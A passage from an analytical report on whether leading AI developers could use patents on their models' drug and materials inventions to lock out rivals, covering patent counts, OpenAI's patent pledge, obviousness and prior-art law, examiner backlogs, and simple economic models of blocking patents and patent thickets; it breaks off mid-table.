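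Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 3 February that OpenAI might pay for a drug company's use of its models and then "get some royalty" from what the company discovered, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). He added that OpenAI had no such partnerships at the time.

The most likely candidate since then is OpenAI's April 2026 agreement with Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic. The agreement covers research, manufacturing and commercial operations. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development* reports that neither company replied when asked whether the deal included a share of drug sales. As of early December 2026, no contract that gives OpenAI a royalty on a customer's discovery appears to be public. Private ones may exist, since companies rarely publish such terms.

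The proposals also differ in how much power they would give OpenAI. A royalty would give OpenAI money, but Novo Nordisk would still decide who could make the drug and at what price. A non-exclusive licence would let OpenAI make or sell the drug, but not stop others from doing so. OpenAI could keep rivals out only if it owned the patent or held an exclusive licence, which neither Friar nor Altman proposed in these remarks. Royalties from many successful drugs could still make a developer very rich.

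### Three routes to owning the patents

A developer gets the clearest title to an invention when its own staff invent it. It can also start before its customers. If it uses a new model internally for three months before selling access, no customer can run the same search during that time. The developer could apply for patents on whatever the model found easily before releasing the model.

Computing power used to search for inventions can't serve paying customers, though. Friar calls compute the scarcest resource in AI and reports that OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and annualised revenue of more than $20 billion, or roughly $10 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, using a tenth of its capacity to search for inventions would have cost OpenAI about $2 billion a year in sales. The real figure could be quite different, since some capacity goes to training and research and earns nothing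 directly. A successful drug can bring in more than $2 billion a year, but most candidates fail, and the developer would also have to pay for laboratories.

Contracts with customers are cheaper for the developer because somebody else runs the experiments. Specialist AI drug companies have sold their discoveries this way for years. In March 2026 Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong-listed company, agreed a deal with Eli Lilly worth up to $2.75 billion plus royalties on sales, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lilly, Insilico Ink Deal on AI Drugs Worth Up to $2.75 Billion* (2026). Only $115 million, about 4%, is paid upfront. Lilly gets exclusive worldwide rights to develop and sell the potential medicines, so Insilico shares in the income but gives up the power to exclude others.

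Subsidiaries are the third route. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind. Its 2024 agreement with Lilly included $45 million upfront and up to $1.7 billion in later payments, according to the personal blog stephenvantran (2026). Novartis paid $37.5 million upfront and expanded its agreement a year later, and Johnson & Johnson signed an agreement in January 2026. Isomorphic also works on its own drugs and could keep the patents on them.

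Anthropic has moved in the same direction by buying Coefficient Bio, a drug development company. PharmaVoice reports that Anthropic already sells Claude for Life Sciences, a version of its model for research, to AstraZeneca, Sanofi, Novo Nordisk and Genmab. These customers may become wary of sharing their research plans with a company that also develops drugs. OpenAI's business agreement limits what it may do with customers' content, but customers have to trust OpenAI to follow those limits. A developer that relied heavily on its own or its subsidiaries' inventions could therefore lose some of the business that pays for its models.

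### What developers hold

Most of the available statistics cover patents on AI technology, such as a training method or a chatbot feature, rather than patents on things AI invents. A patent on a protein designed by GPT-6.2 would be classified with other biotechnology patents and might never mention AI. Nobody has a reliable count of patents on AI-generated inventions. The figures below show how developers treat patents on their own core technology, which is weaker evidence of what they would do with a drug their AI invented.

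In *Inventing AI*, an annual survey, the data company IFI CLAIMS (2026) counted 209,518 AI patent applications around the world in 2025. These are its counts for some of the companies:

| Company | AI applications worldwide, 2025 | AI applications in the US, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 2,162 | 682 |
| Google | 1,672 | 671 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 27 |
| Anthropic | 8 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | None found | None found |
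| xAI | None found | None found |

Samsung, the largest filer, made only about 1% of the world's applications. Huawei came second worldwide with 1,822, and Microsoft third in the United States with 585. Google filed almost fifty times as many as OpenAI. Lily Iacurci of IFI CLAIMS attributes part of the gap between developers to some choosing trade secrets over patents, according to IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (2026).

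WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, counts generative AI patents by family, meaning a group of filings on the same invention. The largest owner is SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, with 2,985 families published between 2014 and 2025. Google has 1,083, Microsoft 865 and IBM 821. SoftBank filed virtually all of its families in 2023, though it is not widely considered a leading builder of AI models. A rich company can evidently build a large portfolio quickly without a technical lead. But the size of a portfolio doesn't show how much it is worth. Only about 9% of the generative AI families published in 2025 included a filing in a second jurisdiction, which is a rough sign of how many their owners thought worth the extra fees.

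Patent counts for the leading developers vary a lot with the method. WIPO found 35 OpenAI filings in late 2025. PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) found 69 families by July 2026, of which OpenAI had filed 49 itself and acquired 16 with the chip company Rain and four with the database company Rockset. Because OpenAI often files the same invention in several forms, PatentVest thinks the 69 families cover only about 35 distinct inventions.

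Anthropic's portfolio is smaller, and most of it was acquired from others. Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2025) lists 18 families with 40 active granted patents. PatentVest counts about 17 families and says that Anthropic originally filed only about one of them and that the oldest came from IBM. GreyB's *Anthropic Patents* instead attributes 12 US applications to Anthropic itself, two of them granted. All three companies sell patent analytics, and their numbers are hard to reconcile, but Anthropic has very few patents by any of these counts.

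OpenAI mostly patents products. PatentVest reports that OpenAI filed for patents on its Canvas writing tool three days before launch and on its Sora video generator the day before announcing it. One patent covers automatically charging less for text that a customer sends repeatedly. PatentVest says that none of the patents covers model architecture, pre-training or alignment. Its own table lists six documents under training, scaling and safety, but most of the patents still seem to cover products.

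Ownership of AI patents is more concentrated in the United States than in China. In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to recognise AI patents and applied it to patents granted in the two countries up to 2023. They found about 877,000 AI patents in the United States since 1976 and 652,000 in China since 2010. A small group of large companies, including IBM, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, dominates nearly every branch of AI patenting in the United States. In China, universities and state-owned enterprises hold a larger share than in the United States, alongside companies such as Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. Small differences between counts of AI patents are unreliable because datasets can misclassify many patents. The study estimates that the US patent office's AI dataset misses more than 60% of AI patents and that most of the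 patents it flags are not about AI.

Google is therefore the main exception to the rule that the builders of the strongest models own few patents. A developer that started patenting inventions in large numbers could change this within a few years. For comparison, Samsung, the largest recipient of US patents in 2025, received 7,054 of all kinds, just over 2% of the total, according to Briefly's *U.S. Patent Applications Plunge 9% After Record High*. Outsiders would notice any change late, because an application filed in November 2026 on one of GPT-6.2's protein designs would not normally become public until May 2028. The developers may already be patenting their models' inventions without outsiders knowing.

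### OpenAI's promise not to attack

OpenAI has also promised to limit how it uses the patents it has. In OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025), a statement of four sentences, the company pledges "to only use our patents defensively". The promise holds as long as the other party does not:

- threaten or bring a claim against OpenAI,
- help someone else to do so, or
- "engage in activities that harm us or our users".

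The condition about harm could nullify the rest of the pledge. A competitor that takes OpenAI's customers harms OpenAI in the ordinary sense of the word, and so does a company that copies one of its inventions. The statement doesn't define harm or explain what using a patent defensively means. Crouch made both points in *The Substance of OpenAI’s Patent Pledge?* in October 2024 and contrasted the pledge with IBM's in 2005. IBM irrevocably promised not to assert 500 named patents against open-source software.

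It is also unclear whether the pledge would cover a drug patent. OpenAI introduces the pledge by expressing support for others' work on "AI model technology", so a court could limit it to that field. A broader reading would cover every patent OpenAI owns, including any future patent on a molecule.

Courts have said little about pledges of this kind. The High Court in London was the first to examine one closely, in a dispute over COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna had announced in October 2020 that it would not enforce its relevant patents while the pandemic continued, and in March 2022 it narrowed that promise. In 2024 the court held that Moderna had been entitled to withdraw its consent, so Pfizer and BioNTech could not rely on the pledge for what they did afterwards. OpenAI could make a similar argument, because its pledge has no end date and doesn't say it is irrevocable. An American defendant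 might answer with estoppel, a doctrine that can stop a patent owner from going back on conduct that others reasonably relied on. But it is hard to show reasonable reliance on a promise with such vague conditions. One of Crouch's readers adds that the pledge might not bind a company that bought OpenAI or acquired its patents in a bankruptcy.

Crouch thinks OpenAI gave up little with its pledge, because its patents were few and weak and market leaders rarely need patents until competitors start to catch up. If that is right, the pledge is least useful for predicting how a developer would act just after losing its lead, which is the situation that matters most for lock-in. The developer would then have the strongest motive to enforce its patents, and it might have many more of them.

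### Patents or secrecy

For inventions in AI itself, secrecy often works better than a patent. Three things mainly decide the choice.

To patent an invention, a developer must publicly disclose how it works. Applying for a patent on a new training method would therefore reveal the method to every competitor, including those in countries where the developer had no patent. The developer would also struggle to catch infringers, because rivals train their models inside their own data centres.

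How easily a rival can copy the invention from the product matters even more. Anyone can see how a chatbot edits a document, so the developer loses nothing by describing the feature in a patent. This fits OpenAI's portfolio, which has patents on visible features but few on training. A small-molecule drug is even easier to copy, since a competent chemist can work out its structure from a tablet. The recipe for a battery material is harder to copy because, although competitors can analyse the finished material, the temperatures and additives used to make it may leave no trace.

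A patent is also less useful if the invention soon becomes obsolete. US patents commonly take two years or more to issue, and a training technique may be out of date by then. A drug takes about a decade to reach patients and can sell for years after that, so the drug company needs most of the twenty-year term.

If a developer keeps an invention secret, a rival may patent the same thing, and better AI increases that risk. The US exception for earlier users covers only those who had already used the invention commercially for at least a year. A developer that expects its rivals' models to find the same invention next month therefore has a good reason to file now. It could also publish the invention, which would stop later applicants from patenting it. OpenAI published much of its early research on training models with human feedback, and PatentVest points out that this now prevents anyone,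 including OpenAI, from patenting what the papers disclosed.

A trade secret doesn't stop independent invention, so a developer that relies on secrets loses its advantage roughly when its rivals catch up. The leading developers' current habits suggest that they expect to win by staying ahead. But those habits come from a field where patents work badly, and the same companies could sensibly rely on patents when they invent drugs, as drug companies do.

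### What protects AI companies instead

If patents don't protect the leading AI companies, something else must explain why so few firms can compete with them. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024) explain this with a framework based on two factors. The first is whether an innovator can stop others from imitating its technology, and the second is whether competitors need complementary assets, meaning the specialised equipment, data or skills without which the technology earns nothing. Gans, an economist who has written a commentary on the paper, traces the framework back to David Teece.

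Where imitation is easy, profits tend to go to whoever controls the scarce complementary assets rather than to the inventor. Azoulay and colleagues think generative AI fits this description because knowledge about how to build models leaks out, but newcomers still need infrastructure that established firms control. According to MIT Sloan's account of the paper, open-source models won't produce the "entrepreneurial free-for-all" that some people expect, for the same reason. Azoulay and colleagues predict an oligopoly and suggest that governments could preserve competition by helping newcomers share access to the scarce assets. Friar's description of OpenAI's business in 2026 supports the emphasis on infrastructure, because she reports that revenue has closely tracked available computing power.

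The argument needs adjusting for drugs. Drug patents work well because a claim to a molecule is fairly clear and a generic manufacturer has to sell that same molecule, so imitation is hard until the patent expires. But complementary assets matter too, and for drugs these are clinical trials, experience with regulators, factories and sales forces. Pharmaceutical companies own most of these assets, and an AI developer's data centres can't replace them.

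In *Why OpenAI’s drug royalties proposal won’t work*, Albergotti (2026) expects drug companies to refuse to trade royalties for free software, because the bottleneck is in the trials. Drugs designed with AI do better than others in phase 1 trials, which test safety, but are no more likely to win approval. Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026) reported in April that only a few AI-designed drugs had reached trials, and that they failed in phase 2 about as often as other drugs.

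This evidence is old, because any drug that finished phase 2 by early 2026 came from tools several years behind today's. Albergotti's objection also applies better to a general-purpose model than to a finished drug candidate. A drug company can choose among several similar models, so none of their owners can charge much, but a patented molecule has only one owner, which is why Lilly agreed to pay Insilico royalties. A developer that offered good molecules with patents already filed would have much more bargaining power than one that offered software. Even so, it would probably have to share the profits with whoever ran the trials, and under a deal like Insilico's the partner would get the exclusive rights.

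Patents on materials seem less useful to the developer. Several different electrolytes may work in the same battery, so a rival can often avoid a patent on one by using another. Manufacturers also need production lines, and customers willing to spend years testing a new cell. A developer with a patented electrolyte and no factory would depend on battery makers at least as much as they depended on it.

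A rich enough developer could buy the assets it lacks. Alphabet is the best placed of the leading developers because it has its own computing infrastructure, a large AI patent portfolio and a drug-discovery subsidiary, Isomorphic. But Isomorphic has partnered with three of the world's largest drug companies, which suggests that for at least some of its drugs, even Alphabet would rather share the proceeds than build a pharmaceutical company from scratch.

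## Would cheap invention make patents easier to accumulate or harder to obtain?

A leading AI developer could afford to patent its models' inventions in bulk, and it would have good reason to hurry, because patents go to whoever files first. But cheap invention also makes patents harder to obtain, because it makes more inventions obvious, adds to the prior art and gives examiners more to read. These limits work best against inventions that many models could have found, so they are weakest during the developer's invention lead, when only its own models can find them.

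### The race to file

Once the US patent office publishes an application, the application counts as prior art from its filing date, long before rivals could read it. It can therefore defeat a rival's later application for the same molecule or an obvious variant. In Europe, if the earlier application was still secret when the rival filed, it defeats only claims to the same molecule.

US law also favors the first company over its rivals. A company's own unpublished applications generally don't count against its later ones, so for about 18 months the first company could keep patenting obvious variants of its molecule while others could not. However, the related patents usually have to expire together.

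Provisional applications make it cheap to reserve an early filing date. The patent office doesn't examine them, and they lapse unless the applicant files a full application within twelve months. At the current fee of $325 each, a developer could reserve dates for 10,000 candidate inventions for $3.25 million, spend the year testing them, and pay for full applications only for the ones that worked. But the early date applies only to what the provisional application properly describes.

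Villasenor, a professor of law and engineering, points out in *Ten Thousand AI Systems Typing on Keyboards* that the fees even encourage applicants to split their filings. At today's rates, one 200-page provisional application costs $1,225, but two 100-page applications cost $650 in total, and a single full application can rely on both. Villasenor suggests limiting how many provisional applications one full application can draw on.

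### What 10,000 patents a year would cost

A developer that wanted 10,000 US patents a year, about 40% more than Samsung received in 2025, would pay the following under the USPTO's *Current fee schedule*:

| Cost | Per patent | For 10,000 patents |
|---|---|---|
| Filing, search and examination | $2,000 | $20.0 million |
| Issue | $1,290 | $12.9 million |
| Maintenance for the full term | $14,470 | $144.7 million |
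| **Office fees** | **$17,760** | **$177.6 million** |
| Patent attorneys (assumed) | $15,000 | $150.0 million |
| **Total with attorneys** | **$32,760** | **$327.6 million** |

The attorney figure is an assumed round number for the cost of drafting an application and arguing with the examiner. The real cost varies a lot with the technology.

The developer would pay only $20 million in office fees when it filed the first 10,000 applications. After about a dozen years, it would be paying for new applications and maintaining older patents at the same time, and the yearly bill would reach the full $177.6 million. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, so that bill would have been less than 1% of its revenue, or about 1.6% with attorneys' fees. The developer could also save money by letting weak patents lapse, since the last maintenance payment, due eleven and a half years after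 grant, makes up almost half of the office fees.

The table leaves out some costs. If the office allowed only two-thirds of applications, the developer would have to file 15,000 to get 10,000 patents, which would add $10 million. Protection in Europe, China and Japan would cost much more than that. The human-inventor rule would also take up some scientists' time.

AI may eliminate much of what attorneys charge to draft patents. According to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, current and former lawyers at Google and Meta told a conference that experienced attorneys in blind tests often judged AI-drafted patents better than human ones. These remarks came from people who have worked at companies that build AI, and a draft that impresses an attorney may still fail in court. But the claim is plausible, since patents are formulaic and millions of them are public.

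In the United States, a company must still apply for patents through a registered patent attorney or agent. If one of them spent five hours checking each AI draft, 10,000 applications a year would take 50,000 hours, or fewer than thirty full-time staff. A developer that can pay for frontier AI training can also pay for those staff, so any limit that stops it will have to come from patent law or the need for laboratory work.

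### Giving the skilled person an AI

The better equipped the skilled person is, the more inventions count as obvious. In *Everything Is Obvious* (2019), Ryan Abbott, the law professor behind the DABUS applications, proposed that once researchers in a field routinely invent with AI, the skilled person should have an AI too, and that eventually the AI itself should be the standard. Under this standard, fewer inventions would qualify for patents as AI improved, until the patent system in its present form ended.

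De Rassenfosse and colleagues agree that examiners will at some point have to assume the skilled person has access to AI. They add that this could widen the prior art examiners may combine. Courts currently limit this prior art to the inventor's field and to material relevant to the problem because a human inventor wouldn't read everything else, but an AI system could.

Villasenor objects that a standard tied to the newest search tools would keep changing, and that it would be unfair to most people because the tools may be expensive and available to only a few. The law already assumes that the skilled person knows all the relevant prior art, and Villasenor would rather treat AI as helping real people catch up with that ideal. De Rassenfosse and colleagues raise a deeper problem. One chemist's insight doesn't imply that other chemists would have had it, because people differ. With AI, it is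 much harder to distinguish the system that found the invention from an ordinary system that could have found it.

This second problem may be fairly easy to solve, because examiners can test a model but not a hypothetical chemist. An examiner could take a widely used model whose training ended before the filing date, describe the problem to it a hundred times, and count how often it proposed the claimed invention. The examiner would have to avoid hinting at the answer, and someone would have to keep old models available. Even so, if the model proposed the invention forty times, that would be better evidence than most of what examiners rely on now.

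A widely available model's routine output also becomes harder to patent as more of it works in the laboratory. US courts ask whether the skilled person would have had a reason to try something and a reasonable expectation that it would work. Only about one in nine of GPT-6.2's new binding proteins bound the intended target, so it is hard to say that anyone should have expected a particular one to succeed. But about 70% of its redesigned nanobody sequences did bind. Once such a model is in ordinary use, an examiner could fairly say that another redesign of the same kind was expected to work.

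Abbott's proposal would do much less to limit patents on inventions made with a developer's private models. Obviousness depends on what ordinary practitioners could do at the filing date, and a model that only its maker can use isn't an ordinary tool. Inventions that a developer filed on before releasing its model might therefore count as non-obvious even if the skilled person were assumed to have the best public model. The proposal would remove many patents on things that rivals could already find, but it would leave those that come from a real lead, which matter most for lock-in.

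In April 2024 the USPTO asked the public how AI should affect the skilled person's assumed abilities, but it appears to have issued no guidance on this by December 2026. No US court appears to have adopted Abbott's standard either. The USPTO and the courts may not need a new rule, since under existing law they already consider the tools in normal use. Under the European Patent Office's guidelines, for example, the skilled person has the normal means of doing routine work and experiments in the field. A challenger could already argue that in protein design those means include a design model.

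### Prior art written by machines

Alexander Reben's website All Prior Art, online since at least 2016, publishes millions of descriptions of possible inventions, made by recombining text from US patents. The aim is to make everything unpatentable by publishing it first. Most of the descriptions "will be nonsensical", according to the site, but each costs almost nothing to publish, so a few useful ones might be enough to justify the project.

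Villasenor argues that databases like this shouldn't count as prior art. A "printed publication" in US law must be something that interested people could find with reasonable diligence. In a case about student theses, the Federal Circuit decided that a library index by author and title alone did not meet this standard. Later, in *Blue Calypso v. Groupon* (2016), it accepted that a document could meet the standard if a search engine had indexed it or if it appeared in a forum well known in the field. A useful sentence among millions of meaningless ones seems to fail both tests.

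More fundamentally, Villasenor argues that the skilled person's knowledge is human knowledge, and that there may be no evidence that any human ever understood what the machine wrote.

Villasenor also gives the best replies. The *Blue Calypso* court referred to a search using "any combination of search words", so a publisher could argue that even a very unusual query is enough. The publisher could also post a list of queries that lead to each invention.

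The objection about accessibility applies better to the nonsense generated in 2016 than to the output of current models. Someone could now use a model to publish coherent descriptions of a million molecules that chemists could search by structure. It is less clear whether a human must have understood the descriptions, because the statute does not address this. The USPTO also raised this question in its April 2024 consultation, and it too has no official answer.

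Prior art also has to enable the invention, meaning that a skilled person could make it from the description without excessive experimentation. This rules out vague ideas such as "a battery that charges in one minute". The requirement is easier to meet for a molecule that any competent chemist could synthesise. In *Rasmusson v. SmithKline Beecham* (2005), the Federal Circuit held that a publication can defeat a later claim without proof that the treatment it describes works. In *In re Antor Media* (2012), the court allowed examiners to presume that a publication is enabling until the applicant shows otherwise.

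Blocking a patent on a molecule by publishing it first may be much easier than obtaining one, because the publisher only has to describe the molecule and how to make it, while an applicant must also show a credible use for it. Rivals, universities or governments could publish their models' output in fields they wanted to keep open. A later applicant might still be able to patent a new medical use of a published molecule. And a rival whose models are six months behind the leading developer's can't publish molecules its models haven't found yet.

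The leader could also use publication to reserve ideas for itself. US law gives inventors a year to file after publishing their own invention, while the publication immediately counts against most other people's applications. Villasenor describes how a company might exploit this by training a model on a field's patents and papers, publishing an enormous database of the model's ideas, and then spending the next twelve months searching it for anything worth patenting. If the database counts as prior art, nobody else can patent those ideas in the meantime.

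This plan has two weaknesses. The company's named inventor would have to claim to have conceived something they may not have noticed until months after the company published it. The company would also lose most of its patent rights in Europe, where an applicant's own publication normally counts against its application immediately.

### Broad claims and test data

A portfolio would be far more powerful if each patent covered a whole family of inventions. The US Supreme Court limited such broad claims in *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), a dispute over antibodies that lower LDL cholesterol by blocking a protein called PCSK9. Amgen described the amino-acid sequences of 26 such antibodies but claimed every antibody that bound to certain parts of PCSK9 and blocked it, potentially millions.

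Amgen said that scientists could find the other antibodies it claimed by following its instructions. They could generate many antibodies and test them, or replace some amino acids in a known antibody with similar ones and test the results. The Court unanimously held that these methods were little more than trial and error and that the claims were invalid. An applicant may leave some reasonable experimentation to the reader, but broader claims require the applicant to enable more.

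A developer that can invent cheaply is therefore safer filing many narrow patents than a few broad ones. A rival whose molecule falls outside all the narrow patents could still sell it, much as Sanofi could keep selling its own PCSK9 antibody.

AI could weaken the *Amgen* limit. If a widely available model can reliably list the working antibodies, readers no longer need much trial and error to find them, so a broader claim may be enabled. But the same model would make those antibodies more obvious. A developer would like to argue that the skilled person has a powerful AI for enablement but not for obviousness. Both tests use the skilled person's abilities at the filing date, so a court should be reluctant to accept both arguments.

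Narrow claims need evidence too. US applications may include predicted results as long as they don't present them as completed experiments, which helps a developer that has a good model but no laboratory. But a prediction isn't always enough. In *In re '318 Patent* (2009), the Federal Circuit considered a patent on treating Alzheimer's disease with galantamine. Although galantamine became an approved treatment, the court held the patent invalid because the application had offered a hypothesis without adequate test results or reasoning to support it.

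Testing could cost more than everything in the fee table. With GPT-6.2's hit rate, a developer would have to test about nine new proteins to find one binder. At an assumed $1,000 per test, finding 10,000 binders would cost roughly $92 million. If each of those binders needed $100,000 of animal experiments, the experiments would cost $1 billion. A large developer could still afford this, but it would have a reason to choose its inventions carefully. It would also need laboratory capacity, which even a very good model can't supply by itself.

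### What happens to the examiners

The USPTO dealt with easily produced candidates in the 1990s, when faster DNA sequencing led to a flood of applications on expressed sequence tags, short gene fragments whose function was often unknown. De Rassenfosse and colleagues report that the office expected the backlog to take a single examiner more than 90 years and cost over $20 million. Bruce Lehman, who then led the office, considered making applicants search the prior art themselves or hiring contractors to do it.

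The more lasting response was a stricter test of usefulness, which required applicants to say what the gene did. The Federal Circuit approved this approach in *In re Fisher* (2005), when it upheld the refusal of claims to five fragments of maize genes. The stricter test made applicants discover a gene's function, which was still expensive after sequencing had become cheap. A patent office that receives a very large number of applications for AI-designed proteins could similarly require evidence of what the proteins do.

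The office still has a large backlog. In April, the USPTO (2026) announced that its examiners' first responses were outnumbering new applications for the first time in nearly a decade. According to Miller Johnson's *More Visibility Into Patent Timing at the USPTO* (2026), applicants in June were waiting an average of 22 months for a first substantive response.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, is less optimistic about the trend. Its *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, published in November 2026, reports that the backlog of unexamined applications fell from about 838,000 in January 2025 to 756,000 in August 2026, but the average wait for a final decision rose by 11% over the same period. The patent office wants the backlog below 599,000, and GAO thinks this is unlikely before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave. The yearly attrition rate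 among examiners rose from 2.9% in fiscal year 2020 to 7.6% in 2025.

One developer filing 10,000 extra applications a year wouldn't overwhelm the USPTO. Examiners completed nearly 545,000 first responses in fiscal year 2024, according to the office's *Patent pendency goals*, so the extra filings would add less than 2% to their work. But the backlog has been shrinking by only about 50,000 applications a year, so five such developers would be enough to stop the decline.

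Delay at the patent office only partly limits a developer's power. The owner can't sue until the office grants the patent, and by then a fast-moving field may have switched to other technology. But the application keeps its filing date and its place in the queue, and US law often extends a patent's term to make up for the office's slowness. Meanwhile, rivals have to decide whether to build a factory before they know what the final claims will cover.

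Overworked examiners may also grant patents they should have refused. GAO reports that the office has cut examiners' training and required them to review more applications. An earlier GAO report cites a study in which about 40% of litigated patents proved invalid, though litigated patents may not be typical. Removing a bad patent is expensive. The office charges $51,875 to hear a full challenge to up to 20 claims, about sixteen times the $3,290 that a large company pays to apply for and receive a patent. A rival facing hundreds of doubtful patents might well pay for licences rather than challenge them.

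The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) hopes that AI will help its examiners keep up. It has more than 20 AI capabilities and is considering more tools for searching and drafting (Will, 2026, *USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says*). Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, thinks AI agents could cut patent review to one year (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). That would be a big improvement, but no office has shown it can do this at scale.

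De Rassenfosse and colleagues doubted in 2023 that patent offices would get tools as good as those of the most advanced applicants. They also expected the law to require a human to take part in decisions, which would limit automation. Offices can now buy access to very good models, so the concern about unequal tools applies mainly to models that developers keep to themselves. AI search should be particularly good at finding old documents that defeat a claim. But it can't find a rival's secret invention or, without test data, show whether a protein works.

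### Would rivals' models find the same things?

The damage that a patent does to rivals depends partly on whether they would have made the invention themselves. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876, and litigation followed for years. Such collisions were once fairly common. Ganguli, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space*, measured them with records of interferences, the proceedings in which the US office decided which of several independent applicants had invented something first. They found that the proportion of patents involved in an interference fell by more than 98%:

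| Period | Interference rate |
|---|---|
| 1864–1901 | 2.71% |
| 1950–1962 | 1.43% |
| 1980–1994 | 0.30% |
| 1998–2014 | 0.05% |

Ganguli and colleagues also used a language model to compare the claims of more than 11 million patents, and found that inventions have generally become less similar since the nineteenth century. This result depends on the method, because a simpler comparison based on word counts shows the opposite trend. The interference records are therefore valuable as separate evidence, though they are imperfect too. Lawyers may have learned to draft claims that avoid a conflict, but this would have to hide an enormous number of collisions to explain the whole decline in interferences.

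If the pattern continued with AI, the developer would rarely patent something a rival was about to invent. Its patents would be easier to defend as non-obvious, but they would also block fewer people.

The explanation that Ganguli and colleagues give suggests how AI could change this. They imagine inventors choosing positions around a circle of possible ideas. Inventors who are close together compete for the same customers, so they need enough distance from their neighbours to cover the cost of entering the field. In the basic version of the model, the distance between neighbours is

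*d* = √(*f* / (*τ* − 1/(2*γ*)))

where *f* is the fixed cost of reaching the frontier, *τ* is how costly it is to adapt an idea to a different use, and *γ* is how costly it is to improve an idea. As the knowledge needed to reach the frontier has grown, *f* has risen and inventors have spread out.

AI could reverse this by lowering *f*. If a model already trained in the field cut the cost of entry to a quarter, the distance between inventors would halve. But AI could also lower *γ* by making each idea cheaper to improve. That would push inventors further apart, because those with better ideas can serve customers over a wider area. The formula doesn't determine which effect would be larger. It also assumes many independent inventors, and a handful of AI developers might behave differently.

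Developers are also likely to reach the same inventions more often because the leading models learn from much of the same scientific literature and their users ask about the same diseases and materials. A rival that narrowly lost a race to file could point to its own result as evidence that the invention was obvious, and US courts sometimes accept such evidence. The argument is much stronger if several models reached the same invention than if only two did.

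Two developers are unlikely to invent exactly the same thing when a problem has many good answers. A protein of 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so two models designing a binder for the same target will probably produce different ones. The second developer can then use its own protein unless the first has a claim broad enough to cover it, and *Amgen* makes such claims hard to get. Identical inventions are more likely when only a few answers work, as in the search for the best additive for an existing battery, and a patent is also hardest to avoid in those cases.

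The interference records can't show whether AI is changing the pattern. They end in 2014, after the United States had switched to giving patents to the first applicant.

### A toy model of the blocking stock

A simple calculation shows how technical progress limits the power of even a very large portfolio. Call a patent "blocking" if it is valid and rivals have no good way around it. Let *F* be the number of patents a developer files for each year, *v* the share that turn out to be blocking, and *δ* the yearly rate at which blocking patents become avoidable because somebody finds an alternative. The developer gains *Fv* blocking patents a year and loses *δ* times the number it already has. The stock stops growing when the two are equal:

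**Blocking stock = *F* × *v* ÷ *δ***

Suppose the developer files for 10,000 patents a year. If 60% are valid, as in the litigation study that GAO cites, and one in twelve of those covers something that rivals can't easily avoid, then *v* is 5%. The developer adds 500 blocking patents a year. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show how much depends on *δ*:

| Yearly rate *δ* | Average time until avoidable | Blocking stock | Stock after allowing for a two-year wait and expiry | Share of stock left five years after additions stop |
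|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 5,000 | 3,400 | 61% |
| 25% | 4 years | 2,000 | 1,200 | 29% |
| 50% | 2 years | 1,000 | 370 | 8% |
| 100% | 1 year | 500 | 70 | Under 1% |

The fourth column assumes that a patent can't block anyone for its first two years, while the office examines it, and that it expires after twenty. The wait matters most when technology moves quickly, because many patents become avoidable before the office grants them. The last column uses the simple formula and comes closest to measuring lock-in. It shows how much blocking power would remain five years after the developer lost its lead and stopped adding useful patents.

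AI would probably raise both *F* and *δ*, since a model that can find inventions can also look for ways around other people's. If filings rose tenfold to 100,000 a year and *δ* rose from 10% to 100%, the simple formula would still give a stock of 5,000, but including the two-year wait, the stock would fall from 3,400 to about 700. A developer would gain from cheap invention only if its filings grew faster than its rivals' ability to avoid them, or if it chose fields where alternatives take a long time to develop.

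Medicine is one such field. A rival might use its model to come up with a substitute for a patented drug in an afternoon, but the substitute would still need years of trials before patients could take it. So *δ* could stay at or below 10% for drugs while it passed 100% for software features.

The calculation also treats every blocking patent as equally important. Seventy patents could be enough to keep a rival from selling a product if they all covered it, but they would be a nuisance to many firms if they were scattered across seventy markets.

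## Can a patent thicket keep rivals out?

A patent thicket is a set of overlapping patents on a single product, all of which a firm must license or avoid if it wants to sell that product. Economists have mostly studied thickets with many owners, such as the patents on a microprocessor or a phone. A developer that patented its models' inventions in bulk might own most of a thicket. It may then refuse rivals access altogether, which is a different danger from the excessive fees that many separate owners tend to charge.

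### The cost of needing everyone's permission

*Navigating the Patent Thicket* (Shapiro, 2001) gives the standard account. It builds on a problem that the economist Augustin Cournot studied in 1838, in which brass makers have to buy copper from one monopolist and zinc from another. Brass costs more than it would if one firm sold both metals, and the two monopolists together earn less than that firm would. The same thing happens when a manufacturer needs licences from several patent owners.

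Suppose *N* firms each own one patent needed to make a product. Royalties are the only production cost, and manufacturers compete so hard that the product's price *p* equals the total royalty *R*. Buyers want *Q* = 1 − *p* units. Each patent owner *i* sets its royalty *r*ᵢ, taking the other royalties as given, and earns *r*ᵢ(1 − *R*).

A slightly higher royalty brings in more per unit but reduces the number of units sold. These two effects cancel out, and the owner's income peaks, when

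1 − *R* − *r*ᵢ = 0, or *r*ᵢ = 1 − *R*.

Every owner faces the same condition. Adding up all *N* royalties gives *R* = *N*(1 − *R*), and therefore

**R = N/(N + 1).**

A single owner of all the patents would instead choose *R* to maximise *R*(1 − *R*), which gives *R* = 1/2.

| Separate owners | Total royalty | Units sold | Total royalty income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
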